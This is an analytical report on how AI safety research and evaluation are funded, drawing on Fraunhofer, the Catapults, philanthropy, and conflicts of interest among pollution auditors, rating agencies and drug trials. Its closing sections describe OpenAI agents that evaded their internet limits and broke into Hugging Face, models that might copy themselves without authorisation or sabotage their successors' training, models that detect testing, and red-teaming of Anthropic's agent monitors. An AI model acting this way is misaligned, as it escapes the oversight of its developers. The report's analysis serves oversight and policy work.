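Tests and filters are fairly easy to sell. A training method to prevent a failure that customers haven't noticed would be much harder to sell, and several years of research into whether such a method is possible would be harder still. An institute funded entirely by contracts would probably do a lot of testing and little else.

Researchers at an institute without clients can spend ten years on a hard problem and never hear that their answer takes too much computing power, or that companies stopped building that kind of model long ago. Client income keeps research close to what companies can use, while base funding pays for work that no client wants yet. Nearly everyone who runs an applied research institute wants some of each, but they disagree about how much.

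Klingner and Behlau, in *Bridging the Gap Between Science and Industry* (2012), explain why Fraunhofer, a contract institute, can't fund long-term research from its profits the way a drug company does from its sales. A new technology takes three to five years of investment before clients will pay for it, and the contracts that follow usually cover only their own costs. As a nonprofit, Fraunhofer also can't sell a product in large numbers. Testing, certification and consulting would bring in quick money, and they tempt AI safety institutes too, but Klingner and Behlau, who both worked at Fraunhofer, thought such work would pull it away from serious science.

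### Fraunhofer's formula

According to Fraunhofer's *Finances*, base funding may cover at most a third of the contract research budget. The institutes must win the rest in competition, ideally in similar amounts from companies and public projects. In 2025 they earned 71.1% of the operating budget this way: 31.0% from industry, 30.1% from German federal and state projects, and about 10% from the EU and other sources. Base funding covered the remaining 29%.

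That rule applies to Fraunhofer as a whole. Each institute's share of the base funding depends partly on what the institute earns, and Klingner and Behlau give the formula that Fraunhofer used in 2012:

base funding = €0.6 million + 12% of budget + 15% of EU income + 10% or 40% of industry income

The 40% rate applies while industry provides between 25% and 55% of the institute's budget, and the 10% rate applies outside that band. Klingner and Behlau don't specify whether an institute in the band gets 40% of all its industry income or only of the part above the 25% mark. The second reading is more plausible, because under the first, an institute with a budget of €20 million would gain €1.5 million when a small contract took it to 25%, and lose €3.3 million when another took it past 55%.

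Take an institute with that budget, including €1 million from the EU. Before counting industry, it gets €0.6 million, plus €2.4 million for its size and €0.15 million for its EU income, or €3.15 million altogether. If it earns 40% of its budget from industry, or €8 million, the first €5 million counts at 10% and the other €3 million at 40%:

3.15 + (5 × 0.10) + (3 × 0.40) = €4.85 million

| Industry share of budget | Industry income | Base funding | Extra base funding for the next €100,000 from industry |
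|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | €3 million | €3.45 million | €10,000 |
| 25% | €5 million | €3.65 million | €40,000 |
| 40% | €8 million | €4.85 million | €40,000 |
| 55% | €11 million | €6.05 million | €10,000 |
| 60% | €12 million | €6.15 million | €10,000 |

If the director pursues more adventurous work and lets the industry share fall from 40% to 25%, the institute loses €3 million in contracts and another €1.2 million in base funding, which is a strong reason to keep clients happy. Above 55%, further contracts bring in little extra base funding, presumably because Fraunhofer doesn't want its institutes to become consultancies. Klingner and Behlau put the ideal industry share at 30% to 50%.

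The formula distributed only 65% of the base funding. Institutes competed for another 15% with proposals for internal projects, some deliberately risky. The rest went to equipment and to uses the board chose, such as rescuing an institute in financial trouble.

Fraunhofer's funding formula is a clever compromise. An institute can spend its base funding on work that no company has ordered, but how much it gets depends on whether companies were willing to pay for its other work. But nobody seems to have shown how much the formula itself achieved. Comin and colleagues found that Fraunhofer's contracts raised its clients' sales, but that doesn't show that another way of sharing out the base funding would have done worse.

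The formula would work badly for AI safety, because income in this field is a poor measure of how widely research is used. Free software such as Inspect would earn its makers nothing under the formula, however many developers used it. And if a government added $400,000 to every million dollars an evaluator earned from OpenAI, the evaluator would have even more reason to please OpenAI.

An alignment institute with a €20 million budget and no income from industry or the EU would get just €3 million from the formula. It might get more if the state counted how many developers used its methods, regardless of who paid. But someone would have to verify the count, and developers seldom disclose enough for outsiders to do so.

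### Few organisations manage a third each

Fraunhofer comes unusually close to an even split between base funding, public projects and industry. *The role of RTOs in developing, and fostering market & societal uptake* (Viscido, Bernard and Coroler, 2025) compared nine large applied research organisations, including Fraunhofer, TNO in the Netherlands, VTT in Finland and AIST in Japan. All nine combined the three kinds of income. An even split was "not common", though some still aimed for it.

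Base funding mostly supports risky research, equipment and new expertise. Competitive public grants support technology that is some years from the market, and industry pays for testing and improving things it expects to use soon. Viscido and colleagues warn that organisations which depend most on industry have to take special care to stay competitive in the longer term. They also found that organisations often work more with companies in countries where businesses spend more on research, so a low industry share may reflect a weak local economy rather than a bad institute.

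Viscido and colleagues wrote for the association that represents such organisations in Europe, and the full figures are confidential. Their public paper describes where the money comes from and what it pays for. It doesn't test whether organisations with an even split do better research or get more of it into use, so it can't show whether a third each is a good target.

Britain adopted the target of funding in equal thirds for its Catapults, technology centres that the state innovation agency, Innovate UK, began opening in 2011, partly on the German model. A witness from one centre told a UK Parliament committee that the government grant bought technology that companies could not normally afford, industry paid to use the centre's equipment and services, and the remaining third came from collaborative projects that the centre had to win in competition. In *Review of the Catapult network*,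 Hauser (2014) recommended keeping this arrangement for successful centres, in line with international practice.

Three years later, EY (2017) reviewed the network for the government and was much less impressed. The centres were "overwhelmingly reliant" on public funding, as Physics World reported, and Innovate UK had not stepped in when they missed their targets. EY made an exception for the manufacturing and satellite centres, which had been more active in finding other income.

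The accounts of one centre show how far off the target could be. Digital Catapult (2021), which helps businesses use technologies such as AI, received £12 million a year in core funding and brought in £21.5 million from collaborative projects and commercial work over three years. Core funding was therefore 63% of the total:

36 / (36 + 21.5) ≈ 0.63

Digital Catapult also counted £25 million in matching funds and in-kind contributions. Including them lowers the core share to 44%, still well above a third.

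Part of the shortfall may not have been the centres' fault. According to Computer Weekly, a parliamentary report noted that they faced caps on collaborative funding, which must have made that third harder to reach. A manufacturing centre may also have an easier time because it owns large machines that companies want to rent. An AI safety institute lacks that advantage, since its most likely clients own far more computing power than it does.

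The *Catapult Network Review 2023 update* (2023) reports that by 2023 the government was writing separate performance indicators into each centre's grant agreement. This seems sensible, since a centre can miss an income target because its work is useless or because its customers can't yet afford the valuable thing it is working on, and the share of income from industry looks the same in both cases.

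### What changes when industry pays

Economists have studied the effect of the funding mix more carefully among university researchers. In "The Double-Edged Sword of Industry Collaboration" (2015), Albert Banal-Estañol, Mireia Jofre-Bonet and Cornelia Lawson followed the engineers at 40 British universities for about 20 years. For each engineer, they calculated the share of public research grants that had a company as a partner, and compared it with the number of papers the engineer published.

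Engineers with a modest amount of collaboration published more than those with none, but those who collaborated heavily published less. Both findings are plausible, because a company can suggest good problems and share its data, but it also takes up researchers' time and may want them to delay publication.

The economists measured how many public grants had an industrial partner, and the government still paid for those grants, so the peak of the hump does not show the ideal share of industry funding for an institute. Better engineers may also both attract more partners and publish more, although the pattern held up under several statistical methods meant to deal with such problems. The outcome measured was papers, which are still far from adoption.

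Tania Babina, Alex Xi He, Sabrina Howell and colleagues came closer to an experiment in "Cutting the Innovation Engine" (2023). They followed researchers at 22 American universities whose narrow fields suddenly lost a lot of federal funding. Individual researchers had little control over these cuts, so the economists could compare those affected with researchers whose fields kept their money. Private funding rose after a cut, but replaced only part of the loss.

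The affected researchers published less, and the papers they no longer produced tended to be the better and more basic ones. They also founded fewer high-technology start-ups. They patented more, but the extra patents were generally of lower quality, and companies owned more of them. Babina and colleagues concluded from these changes, and from contracts between universities and companies, that private funders more often keep the results for themselves.

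These researchers ended up with less money overall and a larger share of it from private sources, so the study can't fully separate the two effects. A researcher whose budget shrinks might drop basic work first, regardless of who funds the rest. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if companies mostly pay for things they can use and own.

A developer that owns an AI safety method may well put it into its next model, whereas a paper can go unread. These economists had no reason to measure this advantage of company ownership. But company ownership would also mean less basic research for the next method to build on, and fewer spinouts.

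None of this research measures safety. Viscido and colleagues describe income, the Catapult reviews mostly assess management and targets, Banal-Estañol and colleagues count papers, and Babina and colleagues track papers, patents and new companies. An institute could do well on all of these measures without making any chatbot safer. The two university studies give some reason to avoid extremes in the funding mix, but no particular support for splitting it into equal thirds.

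### Who pays for AI safety research

Funding for independent AI safety research is far from an even three-way split. Much of it comes from a single grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, set it up and have supplied most of the $7 billion it has given away, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

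*We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The funder committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant went to Resolution, Geoffrey Irving's new nonprofit. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $108 million of the $160 million is guaranteed, while the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs.

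Redwood Research studies how to keep an AI system from doing harm even if its developers have failed to align it. It was one of two groups that OpenAI called in after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Smith reported that Redwood received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient Giving has since published a larger figure, recommending more than $70 million over two years. It also recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. That is more than double what it had given Epoch in the previous four years. Longterm Wiki (2026) copies an entry from the grantmaker's database that shows $28.7 million over three years for FAR.AI.

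| Organisation | Disclosed funding | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million, of which $52 million is conditional | Coefficient Giving |
| Redwood Research | $36 million in 2025, then over $70 million recommended for two years | Coefficient Giving |
| Epoch AI | $68 million over three years | Coefficient Giving |
| FAR.AI | $28.7 million over three years, plus some paid consulting | Coefficient Giving |
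| METR | $17 million through the Audacious Project in 2024, plus a small EU contract | Several donors |
| Transluce | About a fifth from earned revenue | Donors |
| Apollo Research | Seven philanthropic funders and two commercial contracts in its first year | Investors and clients since 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year in 2025 | British government |

Most of these figures are individual grants, not full annual accounts, so the organisations may have other income. Even so, their funding clearly differs from Fraunhofer's. Of the organisations in the table, only Apollo has built its finances around clients, and only the British institute has state backing.

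The UK AI Security Institute also provides some public project funding through the Alignment Project. The fund has £27 million from various partners and has chosen its first 60 grants, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI committed $7.5 million, about a fifth of the total, according to its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. Because a public body runs the fund, no grantee has to please OpenAI directly. The fund is roughly a quarter the size of the grant to Resolution.

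### Philanthropy as base funding

A large philanthropic grant serves most of the same purposes as base funding. Resolution can work on mathematical theories of alignment for years before any developer wants them, and Redwood started studying how to control misaligned AI well before OpenAI had a breach for it to investigate. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, told Smith that Redwood's kind of work clearly would not exist without philanthropy. He thinks that donors should build up this expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and that regulators may later hire these experts.

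Donors can also move fast. Coefficient Giving confirmed a grant six weeks after its first conversation with Resolution. It took 12 days to approve $10 million for an institute where mathematicians will work on AI safety. German ministries don't work that fast, and speed is an advantage in a field where models change every few months.

But the money comes with a weaker check on whether anyone uses the research. A Fraunhofer institute that loses its clients also loses base funding, whereas a typical grant from Coefficient Giving now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Those two people may know the field very well, but they can't tell from a proposal whether a developer's engineers would accept the extra computing cost. The conditions on Resolution's last $52 million concern hiring and computing power, neither of which shows whether a developer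 wants the results.

A donor could fix some of this cheaply, for example by paying a bonus when a developer adopts a grantee's method, or by setting aside money to repeat the best results on a larger model. The second would especially help Resolution, because it doesn't plan any large training runs. The $160 million, though large for a nonprofit, might not cover training one frontier model.

Philanthropy is also less stable than base funding from a state. Klingner and Behlau write that Fraunhofer can expect roughly the same level of support over the medium term, with any change negotiated in advance. The grants to Redwood, Epoch and FAR.AI run for two or three years, after which a foundation can change or end its support without consulting anyone.

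### When the donors' wealth comes from AI

Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, according to *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026). Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026), a research centre on philanthropy, that over $200 million of that year's giving came from donors other than the founding couple. The couple therefore still provided roughly four-fifths. Resolution has no other funder for now, though it hopes to find some.

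AI safety research has already lost one major donor. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, funded by Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency fortune, committed about $160 million to projects that included AI safety. His exchange collapsed that November, and the fund's staff resigned, warning that it would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. Open Philanthropy, as it was then called, paused most of its new commitments in the same areas while it decided how to respond. Even organisations that had applied to both donors lost one and had to wait for the other.

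New donors are about to arrive, but their wealth comes from AI companies. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). The company also plans to put 5% of its stock into a public benefit fund. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Nobody knows how much of the money will go to AI safety rather than to causes such as malaria nets or animal welfare.

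Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. This was partly true before Anthropic went public. Jaan Tallinn, another large donor to AI safety, led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz also invested. Donors also tend to give more when their assets rise. GiveWell, which recommends health charities, says that Coefficient Giving renewed its support partly because its largest funder had more money available.

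An investor would call this a badly diversified portfolio. Fraunhofer's three sources of income can fall at different times, since a recession that hurts its industrial clients need not cut its base funding straight away. In AI safety, a crash would shrink the donors' fortunes, the developers' budgets for outside testing and the venture capital behind start-ups like Goodfire, all in the same few months. In-house safety teams would probably face cuts as well. Of the main sources of money for this research, only governments don't depend directly on AI share prices. (Owning AI shares might also make a donor less eager to fund bad news about AI, but that is a separate worry.)

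Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One respondent thought the chance was "not that low" and passed on an estimate of 10% from Claude. Another suggested that such a loss might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth far less if AI had stalled.

That reply is partly right, since a crash would probably slow the training of new models and give researchers more time. But it would not remove the models that a billion people already use, and a developer short of cash might cut monitoring of those models before anything customers pay for.

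The pledges are large enough that a crash is unlikely to leave the field with no money at all. If Anthropic's shares fell by 80%, the founders' $112 billion would still be worth about $22 billion, many times what Coefficient Giving spends on AI safety in a year. The greater danger is to organisations expanding now on the assumption that the money will keep growing. Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity, and Resolution is hiring quickly at salaries well above the nonprofit norm. If their next grants arrived late or were much smaller, they would have to lay people off, and the surviving AI developers would presumably be the companies hiring at the time.

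## Does money from AI companies bend the findings?

An evaluator that runs short of donations can ask the companies it evaluates to pay. In September 2026 Anthropic hired the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic would pay for the work directly, although Anthropic thought a pooled fund or a government should pay. Neither arrangement exists yet.

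A paid evaluator might report that a model passed a test it had failed. It might also run its tests honestly but ask only questions whose answers the client will like, or find a serious problem and never publish it. These failures need different remedies. For example, repeating the evaluator's tests would expose a false result but wouldn't show which questions it had left out.

Nobody seems to have measured how often any of this happens in AI. Economists and medical researchers have measured it in other fields, and the best experiment was run at factories in western India.

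### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. For most, a private auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the wastewater and the chimney, and sends a report to the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. The written rules seemed strict, since an auditor could work for the same factory for only three years in a row and could lose its certificate for a false report.

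In practice, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory, cost roughly 40,000. So some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. It covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The economists randomly put about half of them under a new system with four parts:

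1. Random assignment: the economists drew an auditor for each factory, and the factory had to use that one.
2. Central payment: a pool of money raised for the study paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
3. Re-checks: staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
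4. Incentive pay: in the second year, the half of auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also re-checked some factories under the old system without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, presumably because a narrow pass attracts less attention than a very low reading.

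Across all pollutants, 55.7% of the re-checked readings met the standard, and auditors had reported passes for roughly another 28.8%. The share of reported passes that were false was therefore about:

28.8 / (55.7 + 28.8) ≈ 34%

The new system cut false passes by about 80%, and the same calculation for its factories gives about 8%. Some auditors still cheated under the new system, where 39% of auditors' soot and dust readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

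Pollution fell too, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The drop was larger for water pollution and too small to distinguish from chance for air. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The average effect depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group. When the economists capped the top 1% of readings, the average drop shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

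### Which part of the package worked

Every factory in the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. It does show that the new system did more than attract better auditors. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a pass at a factory under the new one. These firms knew how to measure pollution, and did so when it was in their financial interest.

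Some weaker evidence supports two of the parts. When the bonuses began, reported pollution jumped at factories in the new system and stayed flat elsewhere, though something else could have changed at the same time. Firms that had recently been re-checked also became more accurate at their ordinary clients, perhaps because they expected to be caught there too.

There is no separate evidence for random assignment or for central payment. This is a problem for AI policy, because central payment is the part Anthropic says it wants. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If a central fund pays but the factory still chooses the auditor, it can choose someone lenient. If the regulator assigns auditors but the fee is too low, they can't afford to take the measurements. Without re-checks, a factory could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report. A fund that changed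 only who pays the auditor might therefore achieve very little.

In 2015 Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment itself. AI regulators would find the rest harder to copy. A second evaluator can repeat a jailbreak test on the same version of a model, much as the colleges repeated a pollution reading. But repeating a test for scheming proves little if the model detects that it is being tested, because both evaluators would get the same wrong result and a bonus for accuracy would reward them for agreeing.

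### When borrowers pay for their own ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors paid for these judgements by buying the agencies' books until about 1970, when the agencies began to charge the borrowers instead. The economist Lawrence White suggests that photocopiers may have been one reason for the change, since investors could copy a friend's book.

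Moody's began charging borrowers for ratings in 1970, and its main competitor, Standard & Poor's, did the same in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies in "Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?" (2012). While only Moody's charged borrowers, it rated the same bonds higher on average than Standard & Poor's did. The difference disappeared after Standard & Poor's began charging them too. Standard & Poor's ratings rose for bonds that were likely to bring larger fees or came from weaker borrowers, where one would expect a conflict of interest to matter most.

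By the 2000s, banks were bundling risky mortgages into securities and paying agencies to rate them. As Kalkar and colleagues point out, a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it gave its top rating in 2006.

The agencies also made honest mistakes, such as underestimating how far house prices could fall across the whole country at once. But one study that Duflo and colleagues cite found that, within a single agency, the team monitoring existing ratings was more accurate than the team handling new business. So the agency was capable of better judgement than it was selling.

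A frontier developer that picks and pays its own evaluator is in a similar position to those banks. But the banks needed a top rating to sell to many investors, while few developers currently need a particular evaluator's approval to sell anything. If laws, insurers or customers begin to require that approval, a favourable report will become more valuable and evaluators will face more pressure to write one.

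### What happens in drug trials

Drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own products. Andreas Lundh, Joel Lexchin and colleagues reviewed the effects of company funding in "Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome" (2017) for Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence. They collected 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. The company-funded studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of 100 studies with other funding found that a product worked, we would expect about 64 of 100 company-funded studies to find the same.

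The company-funded studies did about as well as the others on most of the usual measures of quality, and were better at hiding from patients and doctors who was getting which treatment. However, their conclusions matched their own results less often. Part of the gap may be innocent, because a company is more likely to pay for a trial of a drug that already looks promising. But it can also compare its drug with a weak competitor, or with a poor dose of a good one.

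Trials of antipsychotic drugs show how much study design can matter. Stephan Heres and colleagues (2006) examined company-funded trials that compared newer antipsychotics with each other and found that 90% favoured the sponsor's drug. One drug could beat another in trials funded by its own maker and lose to it in trials funded by the other drug's maker. An auditor who checked only whether each team had followed its protocol might have passed every trial.

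Sponsors also influence what researchers study. Alice Fabbri, Lisa Bero and colleagues reviewed 36 studies of this in "The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda" (2018). Companies tended to fund research on things they could sell. Internal documents showed that some industries had steered whole fields towards topics that supported their legal and political positions.

Strauss and colleagues found that AI companies' safety papers increasingly concentrate on alignment and on testing before release, while problems that appear in use, such as bias, have received less attention. This may partly reflect a sincere view of which risks are worst. But a developer's choice of what to fund can leave some risks unstudied even when its evaluators are honest. For example, it could pay them for years to test whether its chatbot helps with biological weapons and never ask them to study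 whether it worsens users' loneliness.

The clearest evidence on unpublished findings comes from antidepressant trials. Companies had to give their trial results to the US Food and Drug Administration, so Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) could compare the agency's files with the medical journals. The agency had judged 38 of 74 trials positive, and all but one of those were published. Among the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a way that made them look positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the agency had judged only 51% positive.

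Turner and colleagues could find the missing trials because a regulator had a complete list. AI safety has no such list, so if an evaluator and a developer quietly dropped a bad result, outsiders would have nothing to check the published reports against. Recording each evaluation in a public register before it begins would be a cheap way to start a list.

### Keeping the payer away from the evaluator

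The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, has taken half its core funding from car and engine makers and half from the US Environmental Protection Agency since 1980. One committee chooses the research and a different one reviews the results, and the sponsors control neither committee.

The arrangement faced a serious test in the 1990s, when industry groups attacked two large studies that linked fine particles in the air to early deaths. The institute had a new team reanalyse the original data, and in 2000 the team confirmed the link. Carmakers had helped to pay for the reanalysis, even though its result supported tighter pollution rules. This is only one case, but the report would very likely have had less credibility if the carmakers had picked the team.

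Company auditing in the United States offers a more limited model. After accounting scandals at Enron and other firms, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect auditors' work. Public companies must pay a fee to fund these inspections, which are similar to Gujarat's re-checks. But each company still hires and pays its own auditor, so the original conflict of interest remains.

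Kalkar and colleagues go further, proposing a law that would require AI companies to pay into a fund in advance, with larger fees for more complex evaluations. An administrator would choose the evaluators, assign them to companies and pay them. Companies and evaluators would have no say in running the fund. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeating evaluations and investigating incidents. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto that work.

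This proposal closely resembles the Gujarat package. It has no bonus for accuracy, but an evaluator that drew unsupported conclusions would have to redo the work at its own expense and could eventually lose its official status. The proposal also includes grants for new methods and new evaluators, which might fund research on some of the questions that developers would rather not ask.

The fund needs legislation, and a voluntary version would be weaker. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts, gets its money from a trust that Meta can't empty. Meta initially put in $130 million, but the board relies on the company to top up the trust. A developer that disliked its evaluators could let a similar trust run out of money.

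A compulsory fund also puts a lot of power in one place. If political appointees or former AI executives came to dominate it, every evaluator would have the same reason to please them. In Gujarat the economists ran the pool themselves, so the experiment provides little evidence of how an ordinary official would have run it.

Britain's financial regulator can order a bank to undergo a review by an outside expert, and can choose the expert itself, while the bank pays. An AI regulator could do the same after a serious incident without first building a funding system.

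### The evaluators' own rules

For now, each evaluator mostly sets its own rules. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), an evaluator should not own shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially. Anthropic's evaluators meet this standard to different degrees.

METR has the simplest policy on payment, which is to take no money from AI companies.

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows payment from developers but requires disclosure. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations as of November 2026, and OpenAI covers only computing, equipment and workspace in the current six-week pilot. Transluce doesn't own shares in AI developers. Anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer, including through a spouse, must stay out of evaluations of that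 developer's systems.

Transluce also discloses in the policy that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as personal donations with no conditions. These donors may well have given because they wanted tougher scrutiny of their employers, but a harsh report on Anthropic could still upset people who supply almost a third of Transluce's revenue. No rule about company payments or staff shareholdings would prevent that. Transluce deserves credit for publishing the figures, which few people would have guessed.

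FAR.AI's policy in *We are committed to transparency* allows no more than 10% of its annual revenue to come from AI developers or from charities acting for them. Losing all of those clients would therefore reduce its income by at most 10%.

Apollo has investors to satisfy, so it relies more on what its contracts let it publish. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work there. OpenAI could still restrict the work, but readers would at least learn about the restrictions.

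Accenture has the most complicated position. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. If Anthropic paid all of a $1 billion share to Accenture, Accenture would receive $200 million a year, about 0.3% of its annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. By that measure, Accenture depends on Anthropic far less than a small nonprofit would depend on its one big client.

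But the same was true of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books. Enron paid it $52 million in 2000, well under 1% of its worldwide revenue. The Houston partners who handled the account made the decisions, and they depended on Enron much more than the firm did. Faculty, the Accenture business that leads the work at Anthropic, could end up in a similar position.

Accenture also has a stake in Claude's reputation. Stanciuc notes that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and it earns money by helping other businesses adopt AI. A report that Claude was unsafe could embarrass Accenture in front of its clients. Kalkar and colleagues would bar evaluators from selling advice to the companies they evaluate, much as American law restricts what auditors can sell to their clients. That rule wouldn't cover this conflict, because Accenture,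 the evaluator, is Anthropic's customer.

### Friends and future employers

Many AI evaluators used to work at the companies they now assess, or hope to in future. A researcher at a nonprofit may know that one of these companies could offer them a much larger salary, and may not want to annoy the people who would hire them.

The prospect of a job at a company can bias the people who evaluate it, as research on credit rating agencies shows. In "Revolving Doors on Wall Street" (2016), Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia studied analysts who left to work for companies they had rated. Before they moved, these analysts inflated their ratings of their future employers, relative to other agencies' ratings of the same companies, but not their ratings of other companies. However, Elisabeth Kempf found in "The Job Rating Game" (2020) that investment banks tended to hire the more accurate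 analysts, so the hope of a better job can also encourage good work.

AI developers probably want to hire evaluators who find real flaws, which should help. It helps less when the flaw would delay a launch.

One remedy is a waiting period. American law makes an audit firm wait a year before it can audit a company whose new finance chief came from the audit team. A similar rule would have serious drawbacks in AI safety, where few people are qualified and former insiders often know best where to look for problems.

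Evaluators who work inside a developer will also make friends there. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who argued that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results are somewhat reassuring, because the same audit firms became much more honest when their incentives changed. But those auditors spent about three days a year at each factory, while Apollo's staff will spend four months at OpenAI.

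### The case for trusting paid work

Defenders of paid evaluation say an evaluator has little to sell except its credibility. If readers stopped believing Apollo, a developer would gain nothing by hiring it. Apollo's blunt advice on Claude Opus 4 and its joint paper with OpenAI both support this argument.

These examples are encouraging, but outsiders know about them because the developers agreed to publish them. Less favorable findings may have gone unpublished, as happened with antidepressants, where the published trials made the drugs look more effective than the full set of trials did.

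Rating agencies also said that concern for their reputations would keep them honest. They may have believed it, but they collected their fees immediately, while several years could pass between an inaccurate rating and a default. Gujarat's auditors cared about their reputations too, but the factories they audited hired them, so a reputation for leniency won them business.

Reputation therefore works best when an evaluator's future income depends on people who want the truth and can find out whether the evaluator told it. Donors, governments and a broad set of customers can be such people, but they can check the evaluator's honesty only if it publishes its findings. FAR.AI's policy sensibly allows it to delay publishing a finding that would help attackers, but not to withhold one to protect a company from its competitors.

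With those protections, a modest amount of paid work seems acceptable, especially on questions that a second evaluator can check. But if a model needs a certificate before it can go on the market, the company selling the model should not choose who writes the certificate.

Refusing payment doesn't remove the pressure either, because a developer that wanted a gentler report could simply stop inviting the evaluator in.

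## Can outsiders get the access they need?

Until 2026, outside evaluators invited to test a model usually got access to a nearly finished version shortly before its release. They sent it prompts over the internet and studied its answers. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions since it launched GPT-4. These tests can show whether a chatbot will help someone make a nerve agent, but they reveal little about how the company trained the chatbot or what its own staff do with it before release.

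### What a test of the finished model misses

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in internal testing and had got around limits on their internet access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

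Apollo worries that a model can do serious harm while only the developer's staff are using it, in which case an evaluator who arrives just before launch is too late. The model might run unauthorised copies of itself on the company's computers, or sabotage the training of its successor. Whether it succeeds depends partly on the company's safeguards, such as whether monitors cover every agent and whether anyone responds to an alert. A tester with access only to the model can't check those safeguards.

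Models also often recognise that they are being tested, as they did in Apollo's study with OpenAI. An evaluator inside the company can partly get around this by reading records of the model's ordinary work.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make before it continues building more advanced models:

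1. Training did not reward the model for undermining its developer's controls.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
3. The model never tried it while the company was using it internally.
4. The company would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

An outsider with access to the finished model can check the claim about tests, at least roughly. To check the other claims, an outsider needs training data, records of internal use and the monitors themselves. OpenAI wants outsiders to examine claims of this kind as part of a safety case, a structured argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants assessors to ask whether the evidence holds up, whether its teams followed the conditions they had set, and whether its training rewards deception.

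Still, the Hugging Face incident is weaker evidence for embedded evaluators than Apollo suggests. OpenAI's own employees had more access than any outsider would get, and the break-in happened anyway. Access helps only if someone has the time and a reason to look in the right place. Apollo also had an interest in the argument because it wanted to do this work, and it announced an agreement with OpenAI seven weeks later.

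### Early attempts

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that inspectors already work on site in nuclear plants, banks and slaughterhouses. The first embedded assessment at a frontier developer took place in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses.

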